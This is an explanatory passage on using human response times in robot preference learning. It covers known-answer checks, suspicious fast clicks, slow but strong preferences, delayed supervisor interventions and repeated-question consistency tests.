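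The simplest check is to include questions with a known answer. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a study in which 101 people selected and ranked words by sentiment. Before modelling the response times, the researchers removed everyone who got any of five unambiguous questions wrong. A robot could ask a similar question by showing a motion that spills the cup next to one that doesn't. Removing people after a single mistake is strict, since an attentive person can press the wrong button once. A robot in someone's home also can't replace its user, but it can stop using that person's response times and keep a minimum error rate in its model of their choices.

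Very short response times are another warning sign. At a = 2.5, even the careful person would decide between A and B within half a second only about once in a thousand answers. But if the clock starts after both clips have ended, a very short time may come from someone who made up their mind while watching. Clicks made before the two motions differ are always suspect, and so are long runs of fast answers on the same side.

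People with strong preferences can also answer slowly. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop may replay both clips to be sure. Another person may find it hard to weigh speed against distance, even though the two options turn out to be far apart in value. Crowdworkers can be slow because their attention wanders, which Li, Zhang and colleagues name as a limit of their method. They suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times.

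Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied slow reactions in people who supervise a program and take over when it makes mistakes. Supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see if the program would recover. The researchers also expect people to wait longer as they come to trust the program. A slow reaction therefore doesn't mean the supervisor is indifferent, since someone who takes the wheel just before a crash still has a strong preference for avoiding it.

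In their model, a person steps in when the errors within a recent stretch of time add up to more than a threshold, and a distracted or trusting person has a higher threshold. The threshold resembles the barrier in the drift-diffusion model. The researchers ask the person for it afterwards instead of inferring it from the delay, reasoning that people usually know in hindsight how late they were. The robot then ranks a stretch of behaviour that triggered an intervention as worse than one that didn't, if the threshold for the second was no higher. In simulated driving and walking tasks, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore delays.

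The same idea would work for preference queries. After an unusually slow answer, the robot can ask whether the person was undecided, distracted or just checking, and use the response time only if they were undecided. It could ask about only a random sample of slow answers to limit the extra effort. A slider on a few of them would serve the same purpose, since a slow answer with the slider near one end suggests a strong preference.

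Repeating questions can reveal a reversed link between response time and preference strength without asking people about themselves. In the drift-diffusion model, a larger gap in value between the options makes answers faster and more reliable, so across different questions, fast answers should be more consistent than slow ones. If a person contradicts their fast answers more often than their slow ones when questions are repeated, they are probably clicking carelessly. If their slow answers are as consistent as their fast ones, slowness doesn't indicate a weak preference for them. Only the first answer's time should count, because the person may remember the question when it is repeated.

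This test is weak for one person. If someone repeats ten questions they answered fast and ten they answered slowly, and contradicts one fast answer and four slow ones, the result fits the expected pattern, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. A designer can use a pilot group to learn whether the link usually holds for a given robot and screen layout. Until a pilot has shown that it does, the robot should record the times but learn only from the choices.
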